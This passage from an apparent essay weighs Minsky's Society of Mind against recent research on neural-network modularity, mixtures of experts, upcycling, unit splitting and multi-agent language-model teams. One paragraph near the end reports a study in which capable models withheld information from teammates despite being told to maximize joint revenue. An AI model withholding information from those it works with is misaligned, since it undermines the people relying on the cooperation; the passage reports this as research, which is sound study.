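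They obtained similar results for images and text. In an image model called Swin-Base, they separated the content of a picture from its artistic style. Pictures that lay close together in the style part were 16 times as likely to share a style as pictures that lay close together in the content part. When they only sorted the neurons, this ratio was 1.1. In language models, they separated grammar from meaning. For these larger models, they tested which items lay near each other but did not remove anything. These tests show that the information is separable, but the models may not depend on it, because their own experiment with the motion signal showed that a network can contain information it does not depend on.

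Modules of this kind provide only some of the benefits Minsky wanted. Saha and colleagues point out that a brain saves wiring and limits the effects of local damage only if the neurons themselves specialize. Minsky objected to spreading messages over many shared wires because no wire would then mean anything by itself, which would make it hard for another agency to learn to use them. Backpropagation reduces this problem because it can train later layers to extract x from the two mixed neurons.

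### A method that always finds groups

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did not choose any domains in advance. They fed texts to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and recorded the activity of every neuron. Their program sorted the neurons into K groups and the texts into K matching groups, with every neuron and every text in exactly one group. It tried to maximize

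(average activity of neurons on their matching texts) × (balance of group sizes)

The second factor keeps the program from making one huge group and many tiny ones. The program moves one neuron at a time to whichever group raises the score most, does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues could give each of ten groups a sensible label, such as programming, mathematics or writing. With twenty groups, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the largest model, the program scored 25.2 with ten groups, while the best standard clustering method scored 16.9.

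That comparison shows that the program maximizes its own score well, but the program would have produced K groups from any network. Even if the activity were pure noise, it would tend to match each neuron with the texts on which that neuron was most active by chance. The highest of ten random averages is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so the matching groups would still show higher activity, though only slightly higher if each contained many texts. Real texts also differ in vocabulary, so even neurons in an untrained network could respond differently to code and poetry.

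Yu and colleagues provide some independent evidence. A simple classifier could identify a text's category 82% of the time from the average activity of 15 groups in the largest model. Its accuracy was still 79% with groups from K-means, a standard clustering method, so most of this information does not depend on finding the right division. Their main experiments include neither an untrained network nor ablation, the obvious ways to distinguish modules from convenient groupings. The study is better evidence that activity varies with topic than that a model consists of separable parts.

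### Overlap before any learning

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a model with about 410 million weights, from scratch and applied attribution patching after every step of early training. They used 14 tasks from the same domains except formal reasoning, and listed the top 1% of neurons for each task.

Two of the tasks test whether a noun agrees with the word before it, as in "that boy" and "those boys", one with regular nouns and the other with irregular ones. Before any training, these tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons, compared with 1% for random lists and about 4% for a baseline that compared them with a third version, in which an adjective comes before the noun. The overlap changed little for the first 17 steps. In one run it jumped by 7 percentage points around step 19 and by 15 at step 80, and ended between 53% and 61%. A second run also showed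 two jumps, at slightly different steps. The neurons in the shared set kept changing throughout. In the first run, only 165 were on both lists at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 joined and left the shared set at least three times.

Li and Li conclude that the division cannot originate in avoiding interference, because it exists before the network has learned anything that could interfere. But the early overlap probably has a simpler source. In both overlapping tasks, the paired prompts differ in the last word before the answer, such as "that" or "those", so the same difference enters the same random weights. When an adjective comes between that word and the answer, both prompts end in the same word, and Li and Li found that no neuron in the first layer received a score. This explanation is incomplete, because inserting a random word did not have the same effect as inserting an adjective.

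Neurons that respond to the same difference in two prompts are not yet a module, because this overlap appears even in an untrained network, which has no abilities that removing them could impair. The early overlap shows that similar inputs give training a head start in grouping similar tasks, and that overlap alone is weak evidence of specialization. The later jumps in overlap are better evidence that learning builds divisions, since they occurred only in language, the one domain in which the model was clearly improving. The evidence comes from two runs of one small model, and mostly from one grammatical construction.

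### Why divisions form

Han and colleagues favour interference as the explanation for specialization. Brains save energy by using few neurons at a time, but language models specialize without any pressure to save energy, so that pressure cannot be necessary. They argue that predicting the next word of a detective story may require grammar, deduction, physics and an understanding of motives all at once. If these used the same neurons, they would interfere with each other during processing and learning. The argument is plausible, but specialization could have a cause other than saving energy or avoiding interference. Mathematics and gossip differ in their words and contexts, and that alone might result in different neurons being used for each after training.

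Experiments can separate the causes by changing one while keeping the tasks the same. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks with three hidden layers on five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). In some networks they added a penalty proportional to the size of each weight, which drives unneeded weights to zero. They measured specialization with a score that approaches 1 when each important weight serves a single task. In the deepest hidden layer, the score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them but rarely removes them, had much less effect. The first layer remained largely shared in every case.

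Learning five tasks together thus did not produce sharp divisions in these networks, but penalizing connections did. The tasks may have interfered with each other only mildly, since each layer had 300 units and the calculations are related. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which resembles the weaker penalty, so this result does not directly explain the divisions that Han and colleagues found.

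In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson had already found evidence for the same cause in simulated evolution. They evolved networks for a fixed task that combined two separate judgments. The networks became modular when selected for both performance and fewer connections, but not when selected for performance alone. This supports Minsky's argument that, because wiring uses resources, agencies with few links between them are favoured.

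Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had found a different cause in 2005. They evolved logic circuits whose goal changed every few generations. One goal was to report whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w, and the other replaced "and" with "or". Both goals need the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine them. Circuits evolved under a constant goal became tangled, but those evolved under alternating goals had a separate part for each comparison, so a small change to the rest of the circuit was enough to switch goals. This is close to Minsky's story of the duplicated gene, in which separate parts are useful because they can change separately. But the circuits became modular because the alternating goals shared subproblems, and goals with none in common would not favor the same design.

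A network can therefore become modular in more than one way. Similar inputs provide a rough initial grouping, and penalizing connections or changing the goals piece by piece can sharpen it. Interference may also sharpen it, but no experiment has yet isolated interference as the cause in a large language model.

### What each side can claim

These results support the connectionist account of where divisions come from. General training produced the specialization, as Rumelhart and McClelland would have expected. Nobody assigned grammar or arithmetic to particular neurons, and the six language models have no built-in experts. The divisions even follow familiar human categories fairly well, though Smolensky had warned against assuming they would. Different tasks might have revealed different boundaries.

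The result partly supports Minsky, since a single network that handles many kinds of work does seem to develop different parts for them. But these parts lack most of the insulation he described. The specialized neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same layers, and in a transformer every neuron adds its output to a representation that all later layers can use. Han and colleagues also did not test whether the parts can learn separately. That would require training a model further on one domain, such as social reasoning, and checking whether the neurons for another, such as arithmetic, change.

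The adder that learned addition twice is awkward for both sides. Its two parts are well insulated from each other, but the insulation is useless because what the network learns about adding a and b doesn't help it add c and d. Minsky had warned that too much insulation leads to incoherency, and here ordinary training produced such insulation in a network with no built-in barriers between the two sums. Training can evidently create divisions without a designer, but it may put them where the inputs happen to be separate rather than where the tasks differ.

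## Do networks built from separate experts work better?

If training alone can put divisions in awkward places, a designer can build the divisions in and leave training to work out what each part should do. A mixture of experts follows this plan. It consists of several subnetworks, the experts, and a gate that sets each expert's share of the answer:

output = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

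Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for the input x, and gᵢ(x) is that expert's share. The gate is a small network that gives each expert a score and converts the scores into shares that sum to 1, using the same formula as attention. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) worked out how to train such a system so that the experts divide the work, as Jacobs and Jordan's competing networks had done with shapes and positions.

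### How experts come to specialize

Separate experts were meant to reduce interference. If the gate relies on one expert for an input and the answer is wrong, training changes that expert and the gate but barely changes what the other experts have learned.

Dividing a task among experts works only if training measures the error in the right way. Suppose two experts contribute equally and the right output is 1, but expert 1 gives 0 and expert 2 gives −1, for a combined output of −0.5. If training reduces the squared error of the combined output, it raises both experts' outputs equally, because the error depends only on their combination. Outputs of 3 and −1 would give zero error, although neither expert would be right. Each expert would then depend on the other's mistakes and would have to change whenever the other did.

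Jacobs and colleagues used a different measure, in which d is the right output:

error = −log Σ gᵢ exp(−½(d − Eᵢ)²)

The correction to each expert is now its own error multiplied by its responsibility for the example:

rᵢ = gᵢ exp(−½(d − Eᵢ)²) / Σ gⱼ exp(−½(d − Eⱼ)²)

In the example, the responsibilities are 0.82 and 0.18. Expert 1 was off by 1, so its correction is 0.82 × 1 = 0.82. Expert 2 was off by 2, but its correction is only 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. The expert that was already closer therefore learns more. The gate's shares also move towards the responsibilities. One step of size 1 on its scores changes the shares from 0.5 each to about 0.65 and 0.35. The experts compete in the sense that when a similar input comes up again, expert 1 will learn still more from it, while expert 2 can adapt to other inputs.

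Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, with two frequencies describing each sound. At first all the experts moved towards the same average solution. Then small differences between them grew, and some experts specialized in one pair of similar vowels and some in the other. Mixtures of four or eight experts took about 1,100 passes through the data to reach a fixed error, while ordinary networks with roughly as many weights took 2,200 to 2,400. But both kinds of network classified 90% of the test sounds correctly, so dividing the task sped up learning but did not improve accuracy. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1990), however, reported that mixtures generalized consistently better on many variations of the vowel task.

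In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with shares of practically zero.

### More weights for the same computation

Each transformer layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time. Many current language models replace the feed-forward network with a set of experts. A router, the modern form of the gate, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The attention step still uses the same weights for every token.

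Researchers use experts mainly to give a model more weights without more computation per token. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained models with 128 experts per layer, eight of which are active for each token. These models have 14 billion weights but use 1 billion per token. After training on 130 billion tokens, a standard mixture-of-experts model of this kind scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing gives about 25%. A dense model that used the same number of weights per token scored 33.0%. On five tests that require written answers, the mixture-of-experts model averaged 51.0% and the dense model averaged 41.5%.

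That is a large gain for the same computation per token, but the mixture had about fourteen times as many weights in total. The comparison shows that extra weights help even when each token uses few of them, but it leaves open whether a network with a fixed number of weights does better when a designer divides it. The experts also save no memory, since a computer normally has to keep all of them loaded.

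Competition also causes a problem at this scale. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training learns more, so its scores rise and it receives more tokens still. The idle experts in the vowel task did no harm, but in a language model they would waste most of the weights. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty, such as

n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average share that the router gives it. With four equally busy experts, the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If one expert takes 70% and the others 10% each, it rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08.

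The load-balancing penalty depends only on how much text each expert processes, so it can work against specialization. A small batch of text may cover only one or two subjects, and balancing the load within it spreads each subject over all the experts. Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way used the same experts for every subject.

### Subjects or surface features?

Despite the name, an individual expert subnetwork rarely corresponds to a subject such as medicine or law, but texts on different subjects do tend to use different sets of experts.

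Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute part of this to the router, which multiplies a token's representation by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar representations must get similar scores. They confirmed this in five models. Expert specialization therefore depends on how the whole model represents text at that layer. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" used mostly the same experts in the first layer whether it came from everyday text or computer code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Many of the patterns of expert use made no sense to a human reader. When different models answered the same mathematics question, these patterns overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

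In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what individual experts respond to. They used a second network to break a model's activity down into features whose meanings they could describe in words. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them by meaning, using about 50 possible groups. An expert devoted to a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into 16.6 groups on average. The experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, another open model. Each expert's features were typically somewhat more related than randomly chosen ones, but still covered many unrelated topics.

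Lasy and colleagues suggest that interference explains this. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, whereas anatomy and disease often come up in the same text, so they are better kept apart. If so, experts reduce interference with almost the opposite of Minsky's arrangement, which groups processes that work on the same kind of problem into an agency. But the load-balancing penalty would also scatter related topics across experts, and the counts are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

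The evidence is also hard to evaluate. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) points out that experts specialize in well-defined clusters of artificial data, but that nobody knows how ordinary text should be divided among them.

### Experts that share a document

Wang, Bhagia and Min wanted groups of experts that could work without the rest of the model. Earlier projects sorted the training text into subjects by hand and trained an expert on each. EMO instead relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same subject.

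For each document, the program averages the router's shares over all the tokens and puts the experts with the highest averages in a pool. Each token can use only experts from that pool. Suppose there are four experts, a pool holds two, and each token uses one. In a two-token document, the router gives the first token the shares 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second 0.2, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.05. The averages are 0.35, 0.25, 0.325 and 0.075, so experts 1 and 3 form the pool. The second token would have gone to expert 2 but now goes to expert 3.

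During training, the researchers balanced the load over many documents at once, because balancing it within a few documents would have conflicted with the pools. They also chose a random pool size for each document, because models trained with a fixed size did poorly when they later used a different number of experts.

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. They describe the two complete models as matched, but EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower on four of the five groups of tests and 0.4 points higher on MMLU.

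The difference became large when the researchers removed experts. For each subject, they kept the experts with the highest average shares on a small set of examples and discarded the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 point on average and the standard mixture lost about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard mixture about 15. One question was how much longer Harry slept than his friend, given that Harry slept nine hours and the friend slept two-thirds as long. With only eight experts per layer, EMO worked out the correct answer of three hours, while the standard mixture repeated "2005" over and over.

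To test whether the pools are needed from the start, the researchers also took a finished standard mixture and added the pools only for a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. The table gives the MMLU scores.

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout training | Pools in the last stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
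| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

A short period of training with pools thus made the experts more separable, but less so than training with them throughout.

The pools also changed what the experts specialized in. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the standard mixture's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. EMO's groups were subjects, such as health, film and music reviews, and US politics. Experts therefore do not inevitably specialize by surface features.

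These averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, a collection of miscellaneous questions. On those, a small set of EMO's experts did worse than a small model trained from scratch. We should expect this if the experts have divided the subjects between them. The tests mainly show that a few experts are enough for a subject. It would take an ablation to show that the model would fail at the subject without them.

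EMO also offers an early test of separate learning. The researchers took out 32 experts, trained them further, and put them back. The complete model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts alone. Minsky's insulation would also require the model to keep its other abilities after such a change.

### Ideal, learned and absent modules

EMO's experts became usable on their own, but the complete model did not become more accurate. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, investigated when specialization does improve accuracy, using artificial tasks whose correct division they knew. In the simplest tasks, the network received two numbers and a label c for one of several rules, and had to output

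y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

For example, one rule might add the two numbers and another might subtract the second from the first. The researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and compared four designs. One was a single network, and the other three had one module per rule.

- Single network: one large network receives the numbers and the label.
- Learned modules: each module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determine the shares.
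- Learned modules with a hint: the shares can depend only on the label, so the two numbers cannot distract the gate.
- Ideal modules: the label directly selects the module for its rule.

A large enough single network can compute anything the ideal modules can, so any advantage of the ideal modules must come from the solutions training reaches.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks that included versions for networks with attention and networks with memory. The ideal modules won most of the comparisons and learned faster. Their advantage was large when there were many rules, but with only a few, the single network often did as well or better. Learned modules beat the single network overall, but often only by a small margin, because training rarely divided the rules among them correctly. Some modules did nothing while others handled several rules, and this collapse became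 worse as the number of rules grew. The hint helped only a little.

This is good evidence for Minsky's view that a correct division helps when a system has many different things to learn, and also evidence that adding modules does not by itself produce that division. The study was limited in that every model had unlimited fresh data and the researchers did not tune the training settings or use a load-balancing penalty, which they recommended trying.

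No direct replication seems to have appeared, but related work is consistent with the result. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) cites several studies in which modular networks generalized better to new combinations, and others with unstable training and collapse. EMO's experts formed usable groups only under an additional constraint, which matches half of the result. EMO did not reproduce the other half, the gain in accuracy, possibly because Mittal and colleagues drew each rule independently, whereas texts about history and biology share grammar and much of their vocabulary.

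### Copying units to free a stuck network

Minsky expected that copying hidden units with large weights, and then changing one of each pair, would free a stuck network.

Copying a unit does not by itself improve a network. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) proves, for a broad class of networks, that duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the network's output unchanged. Identical copies also receive identical corrections, so they would never diverge without the change that Minsky asked for.

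A small example shows how duplicating a unit can help. Suppose a unit adds its one adjustable weight w to its input and squares the result, and that it should output 2 for both of the inputs 1 and −1. At w = 0 it outputs 1 for each, and the total squared error is 2. Raising w to 0.1 changes the outputs to 1.21 and 0.81 and increases the error to 2.04. Lowering w to −0.1 swaps these outputs and gives the same error, so training is stuck. Now suppose two copies replace the unit, each contributing half the output and, like the copies of the duplicated gene, able to change separately. Moving one to w = 0.1 and the other to −0.1 makes the average output 1.01 for both inputs and reduces the error to 1.96. Training can continue in these directions until the copies reach 1 and −1, where the average output is exactly 2 for both inputs and the error is zero, which no single value of w can achieve.

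But if the right output had been 0 instead of 2, the same unit would also have been stuck at w = 0, and splitting it would have made matters worse, because moving the copies apart raises the average output. Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, derived the general condition. When a network is stuck and two copies of a unit move a small distance ε in opposite directions v and −v, the loss changes by about

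½ε² vᵀSv

The matrix S is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output times the curvature of that output with respect to the unit's weights, averaged over the training examples. Splitting the unit along a direction v lowers the loss if vᵀSv is negative. If vᵀSv is positive for every direction, no small split will help, however many copies we make.

Minsky's conjecture is therefore right for some stuck networks and wrong for others. Theoretical support for it dates to 2000, when, according to *GradMax* (2022), Fukumizu and Amari showed that adding units can turn a point where training is stuck into one from which the error can still be reduced. But *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) identifies ways of copying a unit that leave the network stuck. Large weights are also the wrong sign of which unit to copy, because S doesn't measure weight size.

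A recent experiment comes closer to Minsky's whole procedure, which also included removing redundant copies. Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, give each layer a fixed budget and divide it among the units in proportion to how much the layer above uses them. They measure use as a unit's activity multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, which is close to Minsky's criterion. Every 100 updates, their method can split units that have a large share of the budget and removes units that have a very small share. A new unit may start as a noisy copy of its parent or as a mixture of the parent's weights and random ones.

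In one test, a network using this procedure kept its accuracy at 94% to 95% over 800 successive tasks in which old knowledge quickly became useless, while ordinary networks of the same size fell from 94% to 91%. In another, a trained network had to adapt to a narrower range of content. The procedure made it 1.0 to 1.2 points more accurate than further ordinary training did, with 24% to 60% of the computation. The gain disappeared when the same number of randomly chosen units divided and died.

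The networks were small, and the benefits shrank with a simpler training method. Units also divided throughout training, not only when training got stuck. Because the second network lost units overall, the gain may have come more from removing the right units than from copying the right ones.

### Turning a dense model into experts

Developers of language models copy whole layers in a similar way. *Router Upcycling* (2025) describes the basic method of upcycling, in which developers duplicate each feed-forward network in a trained dense model several times to make the experts, add a router with random weights, and continue training. This closely resembles gene duplication, since every expert starts with a working function and can then develop separately.

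The copies are slow to diverge, which *Marco-MoE* (2026) attributes to their identical starting weights. It instead cuts the dense layer into slices that become different experts, and reports that training then converges faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes combining the two methods by cutting a layer in half, copying both halves, and setting up the router so that each token initially uses one copy of each half. The new model therefore starts with the same output as the old one.

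Upcycling gives a head start, but the advantage may not last. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test in which Muennighoff and colleagues converted a model with about a billion weights, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture with eight experts per layer and compared it with a mixture that started from random weights. The upcycled model was better at first, but the other caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to overtake it at around 600 billion, although it had seen far less text in total. The experts' shared origin may also have a lasting effect on them. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that upcycling is why the experts in one of Mistral's models specialized so little.

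Researchers have tried the remedy Minsky suggested for single units, which is to change the copies. One method adds random noise to some of the copied weights. Another, Drop-Upcycling, replaces some of them with fresh random values, and Nakamura and colleagues found in 2025 that this can improve specialization and long-run learning. But every such change erases part of what the dense model had learned. *SPRI* (2026) compared upcycling methods on translation from English into 15 languages, with too little data to repair the damage. All the earlier methods did worse than training the dense model further, even when their experts had become diverse. Their outputs had also drifted further from those of the original model.

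## Do systems of several cooperating models outperform one?

Upcycling produces experts that still share a router and attention weights. Developers can also leave models intact and connect them through text. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a team, several agents divide a job, often with one as a manager that hands out subtasks and collects reports.

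A team of AI agents has the division of labour, the managers and the limited messages of Minsky's society, but its parts are very different. Singh compares one of Minsky's agents to a simple subroutine, and warns against thinking of his societies as much like human communities. A team of AI agents is rather like a human community, because each member is a complete general model that could attempt the whole job alone. The members also understand each other's messages, whereas Minsky wanted to explain how parts could cooperate without that understanding. In many teams, the members are copies with the same weights and differ only in what they have read. Experiments with these teams can therefore test the effects of insulating parts from one another while a system is working, but not whether the parts should learn separately.

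In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and Faccio (2023) explicitly took up Minsky's idea. They built societies of up to 129 members, including language models and specialized networks, which interviewed each other to caption images, answer questions about them and do other practical tasks. New members were easy to add because all of them communicated in ordinary language. Zhuge and colleagues report that the societies overcame limitations of single language models. But a model that cannot process images will obviously benefit from a partner that can, so this result is little help in deciding whether to divide a job that one model could do.

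### Debate among copies of a model

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The group did better than a single copy on six tasks, including choosing chess moves and answering factual questions.

The debaters also used much more computation. Five copies debating for three rounds make 15 calls to the model, and in each of the last two rounds every copy reads four other answers, which adds 40 readings. If an answer accounts for a quarter of the tokens in a basic call, the debate uses as many tokens as 15 + 40 × 0.25 = 25 basic calls. A single model could use those tokens to answer the question 25 times and take a vote. If a question has two options, each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a majority of five answers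 will be right 68% of the time without any discussion.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) compared debate with voting on 14 combinations of model and test. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives the averages as 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for debate and 74.7% for a vote among five answers. The vote used the answers the debaters gave before reading each other's, so on average the discussion made the result worse.

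Debate between models corrects some mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), models changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. But a vote among nine independent answers did at least as well as debate on every task where there was room to improve, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens.

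Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a model of when discussion helps. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 10% of the right ones wrong. A group that starts with 50% of its answers right gains 10 points and loses 5, so it rises to 55%. A group that starts at 80% gains 4 points and loses 8, so it falls to 76%. Both groups move towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, so discussion helps groups that start below that level and harms those that start above it.

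*PACE* also reviews nine studies of teams. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote among independent answers. In 53 of these, the team did no better than the vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they are not a fair sample of research on teams, but they show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a team's advantage.

### One AI agent against several on the same budget

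Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single model to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so a model that made perfect use of C would never do worse than the team.

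Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, giving each team the same number of thinking tokens as a single model. The single model was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. This result is difficult for Minsky, but the theorem assumes a reader that can use everything at once, and he recommended insulation for minds that can't do this. Tran and Kiela also predict that teams will perform as well as a single model when a text is too long or noisy for the single model to use well.

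Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work. Teams and single AI agents had the same total budget. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and two kinds of team. In one, the members work alone and a program combines their results without checking them. In the other, a manager divides the work and checks it.

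| Work | One AI agent | Team without messages | Team with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

A third kind of team, whose members discussed the work as equals, did slightly better than a single AI agent on web searches (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The software and command-line figures are less certain, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

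Financial analysis divides easily. One AI agent can read a company's filings while another follows regulatory news and a third considers the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, the steps depend on each other. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A managed team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third member's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory.

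The best-supported statistical result is that teams help less when a single AI agent already does well. *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) puts the break-even point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Room for improvement cannot fully explain when teams help. Single agents did about as badly on web searches and command-line tasks as on financial analysis, yet teams gained little on web searches, and adding a manager worsened results on command-line tasks. Whether the work divides into parts probably matters too.

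In later studies, teams of models mostly did no better than a single model. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team used two to three times as much computation as a single AI agent but only matched its score of 73.9%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models writing software together did worse than one alone.

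### How errors spread

Kim, Gu and colleagues used records of the work to estimate how much each arrangement amplified errors. Compared with a single AI agent, teams whose members exchanged no messages amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, teams of equals by 7.8 and teams with a manager by 4.4. An isolated member's mistake goes straight into the final result, but in a team with a manager, the manager has a chance to catch it first.

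These error amplification factors measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, so they sound more alarming than the results justify. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single AI agents did. Error amplification by itself did not predict success in an analysis that controlled for other features of the teams.

A manager can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how many members of a team adopted a mistake, and found that it spread fastest in highly connected teams and in teams with a central hub. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the manager's checking. A manager that detects a mistake stops it, but one that accepts it passes it on to everybody, so Minsky's question of who watches the watchers applies here too.

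### The price of communication

Minsky gave no way to measure the balance between too much interaction and too much insulation. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured how many more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) each kind of team took than a single AI agent.

| Arrangement | Extra turns | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | none | 46.6% |
| Team without messages | 58% | 37.0% |
| Team of equals | 263% | 47.7% |
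| Team with a manager | 285% | 46.3% |
| Manager plus discussion among members | 515% | 45.2% |

According to one study, teams work best with 200% to 300% extra turns. Among teams, success peaks at a moderate level of communication, as Minsky would have predicted. But this peak is based on only four arrangements, which also differ in other ways, and the best team beat a single AI agent by only about one point.

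Because the token budget is fixed, extra turns leave fewer tokens for each turn. According to a formula that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to their data, a team of three needs about 24 turns and a team of six about 69. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, the average turn shrinks from about 200 tokens to 70. In 1988, Minsky and Papert warned about a similar thinning of resources.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. They asked GPT-5.6 models to write equivalents of 200 programs that the models could run but whose code they could not read. In each team, a lead agent assigned subtasks to workers, which saw only their own subtask and reported back when they had finished. The study did not give teams and single agents equal budgets, so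 a single agent might have done as well by thinking more.

The comparisons between teams are more informative. A lead model that used workers only to investigate the program and plan, and wrote the code itself, did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Workers built on a cheaper model were useful for planning, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead alone. On a second set of tasks, which supplied an outline of the program, delegating the coding helped most. The best way to divide the work therefore depended on which stage was hardest.

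Samway and colleagues then let all the AI agents message each other while they worked. Teams of the two stronger models did no better, and teams of the weakest lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive the results anyway. This fits Minsky's view that managers should work from summaries and that most other connections are unnecessary.

However, summaries can leave out what matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five copies of a small model to choose between four candidates. Every copy saw the same four facts favouring a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts favouring the right one. A single copy that received all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After a debate, the five copies chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. When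 a copy and its four partners all named the wrong candidate, it changed its answer only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when it read irrelevant messages instead. The copies saw too little of each other's evidence and too much of each other's conclusions, so changing only the number of messages would not have solved the problem.

AI agents can also fail to share information for reasons that would not arise in Minsky's mindless agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of models instructed to maximize their joint revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their cooperation.

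### Several voices in one model

A single model may do well partly because its reasoning can work like a debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) cite Minsky and look for multiple points of view in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They used another language model to count questions with answers, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations in the reasoning on 8,262 problems. All four were more common in QwQ-32B than in a similar model without training in reasoning, even after adjusting for length. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had clearly more questions with answers, changes of perspective and reconciliations than its own counterpart's. In the reasoning on one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

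The judging model estimated the number of speakers in unlabelled transcripts of human debates fairly well. But those debates had real speakers, whereas a line like "Wait, that can't be right" may just come from one reasoner checking its work.

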